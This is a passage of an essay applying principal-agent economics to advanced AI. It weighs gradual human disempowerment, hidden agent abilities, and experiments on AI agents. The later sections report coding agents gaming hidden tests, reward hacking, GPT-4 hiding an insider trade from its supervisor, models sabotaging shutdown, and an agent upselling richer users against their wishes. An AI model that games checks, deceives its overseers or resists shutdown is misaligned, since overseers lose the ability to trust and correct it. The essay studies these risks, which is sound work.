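Jan Kulveit and colleagues raised a related worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), also presented as a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. The paper argues that humans could lose their influence without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power, because machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Governments and companies now have practical reasons to look after people, because they depend on them as workers and taxpayers. Those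 reasons would weaken once machines could do the work, and losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another. In this view, aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent the loss of influence.

Davidson, who had defended Christiano's scenario against Hanson in 2020, was unconvinced. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argued that people would lose their wages but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, their pay might fall to subsistence because more AI workers would be easy to make, and governments could tax whatever was left. He expected a small group of humans to gain most of the economic power, but he didn't think humanity as a whole would lose it unless the AI systems were misaligned. The leaders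 of the main governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to coordinate. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit replied that owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government raises or spends it. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. One of the paper's defenders added that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Hanson's retirees would be in the pensioner's position, with no work to fall back on if the law failed them. Another commenter objected that the kings' loss of power looks more like a violent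 takeover than a gradual one, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and his son James II was overthrown.

Davidson and Kulveit disagreed about culture for similar reasons. Davidson thought that people with money would still decide which films, ideas and companions succeeded, even if AI produced them all. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. For example, he thought anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money had influenced Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AI systems producing the culture, but he granted that people might come to favour handing over control even while they remained rich.

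Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. He argued that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that might slow it, such as people noticing the problem, organising and fighting back. He expected serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. His objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance might fail, and Christiano expected countries that tried to slow the process to fall behind.

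People also disagree about how much influence humans would have to lose for it to be a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone doesn't qualify, because people delegate decisions all the time and can still change the rules. By this standard, Hanson's retirees could be permanently disempowered even while living in great comfort. Davidson's capital owners would keep their power as long as they could replace the AI systems that managed their money, but they would first have to recognise when a far more capable system was serving them badly.

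## Whether a smarter agent costs its principal more

Christiano pointed out in the comments on the 2019 post that the models Hanson relied on assume the principal and agent are both perfectly rational, so they can't show what a gap in intelligence would do. Rohin Shah added that a perfectly rational principal is never worse off delegating than doing the job herself, because she would refuse any arrangement that left her worse off. The standard model therefore rules out the disputed outcome by assumption.

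Christiano thought a gap in intelligence would act like a gap in information. He believed economists usually model differences in cognitive ability by giving one side facts that the other lacks, even if the other could in principle have deduced them. A homeowner who can't work out from the materials how likely her roof is to leak is no better off than one who has never seen the materials.

Hanson answered that only some information causes agency failures, such as information about the agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of it. He wrote that, in human experience, smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents. He added that economists have some models of limited principals with perfectly rational agents, and that these "don't display huge added agency rents". He said that anyone who disagreed should offer a concrete model. But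 information about an agent's ability includes what it could do, and a much smarter agent probably has more options that its principal has never thought of, so Hanson's own category seems to cover the case that worries his critics.

### The search for a limited principal

In November 2019 a reader on LessWrong asked Hanson which models he meant. Hanson linked a Google Scholar search for "principal agent", but the reader had already looked there and in the review papers cited in Hanson's post and had found none. Hanson then suggested adding "bounded rationality", economists' term for reasoning limited by time, knowledge or ability, and linked three papers. A reply pointed out that none of them fitted, because in each either the agent was limited and the principal perfectly rational, or both were equally limited.

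Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, consulted several contract theorists, and found two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could certainly limit the principal but mostly hadn't, because of the questions they ask. Research on exploitative contracts, for example, studies the mistakes individuals make when dealing with a more capable firm, and there the firm is the principal. One reader complained that Carlier and Davidson hadn't described their search, so nobody could repeat it or see what it had missed. The criticism is fair, but it was Hanson who had said the models existed, and the papers he linked didn't contain them. His claim that such models show no large added rents therefore has little support, though this doesn't mean the rents would be large.

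### A trick the homeowner doesn't know about

The roofer example can include unawareness, meaning the principal doesn't know that the agent could take some action. In the original job, a bonus of 20 for a dry roof makes careful work worthwhile for the roofer, whose effort costs him 6. The homeowner keeps 64, compared with the 40 she would get from doing the job herself.

Suppose a smarter roofer knows of a free coating that hides two leaks in five. His careless work still produces a sound roof only 50% of the time, but with the coating the roof appears dry 70% of the time. Careless work with the coating now earns him 0.7 × 20 = 14 on average, while careful work earns him 10 after his effort, so he chooses careless work and the coating. On average, the homeowner pays 14 for a roof worth 50 and keeps 36, less than if she had done the job herself.

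If she knew about the coating, she would pay no bonus. Care would raise the chance of an apparently dry roof by only 0.1, so she would have to offer 60 to induce it. That would leave her with 32, while accepting careless work would leave her with 50. If she doesn't know about the coating, and it also rots the timbers and does damage of 100, she ends up with −64.

| Case | Roofer's gain | Homeowner keeps |
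|---|---|---|
| No coating | 10 | 64 |
| Coating, and she knows | 0 | 50 |
| Coating, and she doesn't know | 14 | 36 |
| Coating that rots the timbers, and she doesn't know | 14 | −64 |

The roofer gains the same 14 whether or not the timbers rot, so his rent gives no hint of the disaster.

A homeowner who only suspected a trick could protect herself. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that the roofer has the destructive coating, offering the bonus is worth 64 − 128*p* to her. She should drop the bonus once *p* exceeds about 11%, assuming a roofer who can't earn one won't use the coating. For AI, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyses when delegation is still rational given uncertainty about both the system's alignment and its capability. But Carlier and Davidson noted that competition, perhaps in wartime, could make a serious risk worth taking for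 one principal while leaving humanity worse off.

The homeowner's ruin follows directly from the model's assumptions that the roofer has a ruinous option and that she doesn't know about it. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, said much the same of such models. He described a principal who rewards a cut in carbon dioxide because she thinks carbon capture is the only way to achieve it. If another chemical reaction would also cut carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, she may be paying for that reaction instead. Garrett suggested that economists give such cases little attention because the conclusion is "so immediate", and he warned against inferring from their research that such perverse incentives can't occur.

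Carlier and Davidson concluded that unawareness models would teach little about AI, because the real uncertainty is whether people will overlook a catastrophic action, and a model has to assume the answer. Hanson found this arbitrary. He argued that real agency relations already contain plenty of unawareness, so economists would have had every reason to add it to their models if models without it failed to explain much of what happens. He said critics should either argue that unawareness of AI differs in type or scale from the ordinary human kind, or accept a "mild burden of proof" and build the models. He added that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow pretty directly from its assumptions, as those of supply and demand do. Carlier and Davidson granted that a sudden AI catastrophe implies unawareness on a very different scale, and that this departure from past experience counts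 against the scenario. But they thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden, massive gap in intelligence.

They had also called agency models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can change the conclusions. Hanson replied that thousands of critics say this about economic theory and could say it about any theory in any field. The authors answered that they weren't dismissing theory, only pointing out that the existing models describe situations different from the one at issue. Hanson still considered this the generic complaint. Another commenter thought brittleness was a bigger problem in some fields than in others, since physicists' theories are reliable enough to send a probe to a planet millions of miles away.

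Hanson is right that brittleness alone proves little. But the complaint about limited principals concerns a specific assumption, which nearly all the models share and very capable AI would violate.

### Agents that hide their abilities

*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) presents a model close to the one Hanson asked for. The agent conceals some of the ways it could do a job, for instance by consistently working less efficiently than it can. The principal wrongly assumes she has seen them all and offers the contract that would be best for her if she were right.

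Suppose a piece of software is worth 100 and costs its developer 20 in effort. A principal who knew this could pay 20 and keep 80. If she can't check his costs, he can behave as though the work cost him 100. She then pays him 100 and he takes the surplus of 80. If she can check, he has to incur whatever costs he shows her, so he can only hide his efficiency by wasting effort. Deng and Li proved that he can still get at least 1/*e* of the greatest possible surplus, or about 37%. In one of their examples, where costs rise in proportion to the value of the work, the principal also gets 37% and the rest is wasted. On the software job, that would leave each with about 29. In other cases her share can be arbitrarily small.

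These are large losses compared with the 80 she could have kept, and they come from her ignorance of what the agent can do. But her payoff never falls below zero, because she sees the outcomes correctly and won't pay more than she thinks they are worth. The homeowner did worse because the roofer could fake the outcome. Deng and Li's agent needs only secrecy and patience, so their result applies to smarter agents only to the extent that intelligence gives them more to hide.

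*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) finds that agents with higher costs than the principal has imagined would tell her so, because otherwise she would offer them nothing worth accepting. If she is unaware only of more efficient agents, none of them would tell her. An unaware principal may also delegate too freely. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) describes a model by Lei and Zhao in which principals who are unaware of more contingencies delegate a larger set of projects.

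### Paying and checking AI agents

AI may remove one ordinary source of rents. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observed that most people dislike work, but developers could in principle design AI agents that don't shirk. If the roofer didn't mind the work, he would need no bonus and earn no rent. But Hadfield and Koh also compared specifying an AI's reward to writing a contract, which can't cover every situation, and concluded that people can't be sure what an AI agent is optimising. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubted that incentives, monitoring and enforcement would work well on agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

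Standard methods work when the principal knows how the agent might cheat. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an AI agent that may secretly use a cheaper language model to save money. The principal can make the better model worth using by giving the agent a large enough share of the value it produces. In tests based on six pairs of open-weight models, simple learning algorithms acting as principal and agent settled on contracts close to those the theory predicted.

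*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a whole economy in which AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to raising a proxy score, such as a test result. Market prices limit this diversion. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Since the agents also value profit, they then divert less. However, diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, and that risk makes useful work less rewarding compared with the proxy. The economy can settle at low or high diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

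Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied low diversion. This is weak evidence about real economies, but the price mechanism gives some theoretical support to Hanson's expectation of modest losses. Pinter's model also produces a result similar to Christiano's example of neighbouring kingdoms. Each firm ignores how its own AI capacity affects wages and the shared risk, so under some conditions firms collectively buy too much, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. In a two-sector version, they can instead buy too little. However, the model varies the amount of AI that firms install and holds the AI's intelligence fixed.

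In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu came closer to Christiano's worry about what people can measure. They compared the cost of having an AI do a task with the cost of having a human expert check the result. More computing power and knowledge reduce the cost of doing the task. The cost of checking it depends on the expert's wage and experience and on how long the outcome takes to appear, from milliseconds for a code error to years for a venture capital investment. Their "Measurability Gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect the gap to widen and firms to use AI even for tasks people can't afford to verify, because the firms keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

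The result depends heavily on how they set up the costs. Their verification formula doesn't include computing power, so better AI doesn't directly make checking cheaper. They argue that AI checkers would share the blind spots of the systems they check, which is plausible but could be wrong. They also assume that unverified work adds nothing to output, although people benefit from plenty of work that nobody checks.

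### Trials with AI agents

In a 2023 experiment, Phelps and Ranson told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to buy a car in a customer's best interests while also representing Shell Oil and its profits. The customer preferred an electric car, and the models had to choose between a Tesla and a petrol Porsche. GPT-4 chose the Porsche in about 97% of trials. GPT-3.5 chose it in about two-thirds of trials when told that Shell would see its explanation, and almost never when Shell wouldn't.

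The more capable model served the customer worse, but mainly because it followed the instructions about Shell more faithfully. Neither model kept anything for itself. The trial covered only two models and one car purchase, so it shows little about capability in general, and both models are long out of date.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives better evidence on what a stronger agent is worth. In December 2025, AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. In two of the market's four runs, the researchers randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling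 it and $38 when Haiku was.

Hanson's child monarch would thus benefit from hiring the more capable adviser. But the gain came partly from the other side, as Christiano's story of the neighbouring kingdom suggests, and the losers didn't notice. Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced. Of the 28 people who had each model as their agent once, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The agents had no evident aims of their own, so the trial provides little evidence about rents.

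In most other bargaining experiments, more capable models also did better. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the Qwen model won better prices as both buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that at least one side accepted a loss-making contract in 22.4% of deals between basic models, 0.6% between mid-range ones and none between the most capable. One exception is *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), in which the small model GPT-4.1-nano frequently captured the full surplus as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even from a strong position.

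An agent's knowledge can also work against the person it serves. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes "adversarial delegation", in which a personal AI agent infers how wealthy its user is and recommends more expensive options to richer users, even if they ask it not to. This can happen without the agent having any intentions. Christiano's comparison of intelligence with information fits this case well, since the agent deduces the user's wealth from data that the user handed over for another purpose.

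### Whether stronger models cheat more

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests used the same features together, as the specification required. The researchers measured gaming by the difference between the two pass rates. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models, as judged by a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden ones.

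This favours Hanson, although weaker models may fail the hidden tests because they write worse code. Some gaming was clear, as when an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. The gap also grew with the length of the task, from a maximum of 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines to a maximum of 100 points on programs over 25,000. People tend to give more capable agents longer jobs, so a principal could face more gaming in total even if stronger models game less on any given job. Hanson's "all else equal" leaves out this change in what people delegate.

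Other results are less clear. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted opportunities to cheat and found that a model's cheating in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models with no training on the tasks earned high visible scores while failing hidden safety objectives. Further training of smaller models didn't correct this at any size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before finding the safe one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment on reasoning models and accepts that it measured gaming reasonably well, but is cautious about applying the result outside the laboratory. In all such tests, the researchers know what honest success looks like,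 but they can't measure tricks they haven't imagined, and a much cleverer agent would have its greatest advantage in finding those.

Evidence on misreporting comes mostly from demonstrations that it can happen. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal insider trade and hid the real reason from its supervisor, though nobody had told it to deceive. They also cite 2025 tests by Schlatter and colleagues of whether models would let people shut them down during a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly told to allow it. Under still stricter instructions, Grok 4 resisted in roughly 72–97% of tests, while Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. These were all leading models of the same period, so the differences probably come more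 from how each company trained its model than from how capable the model was.
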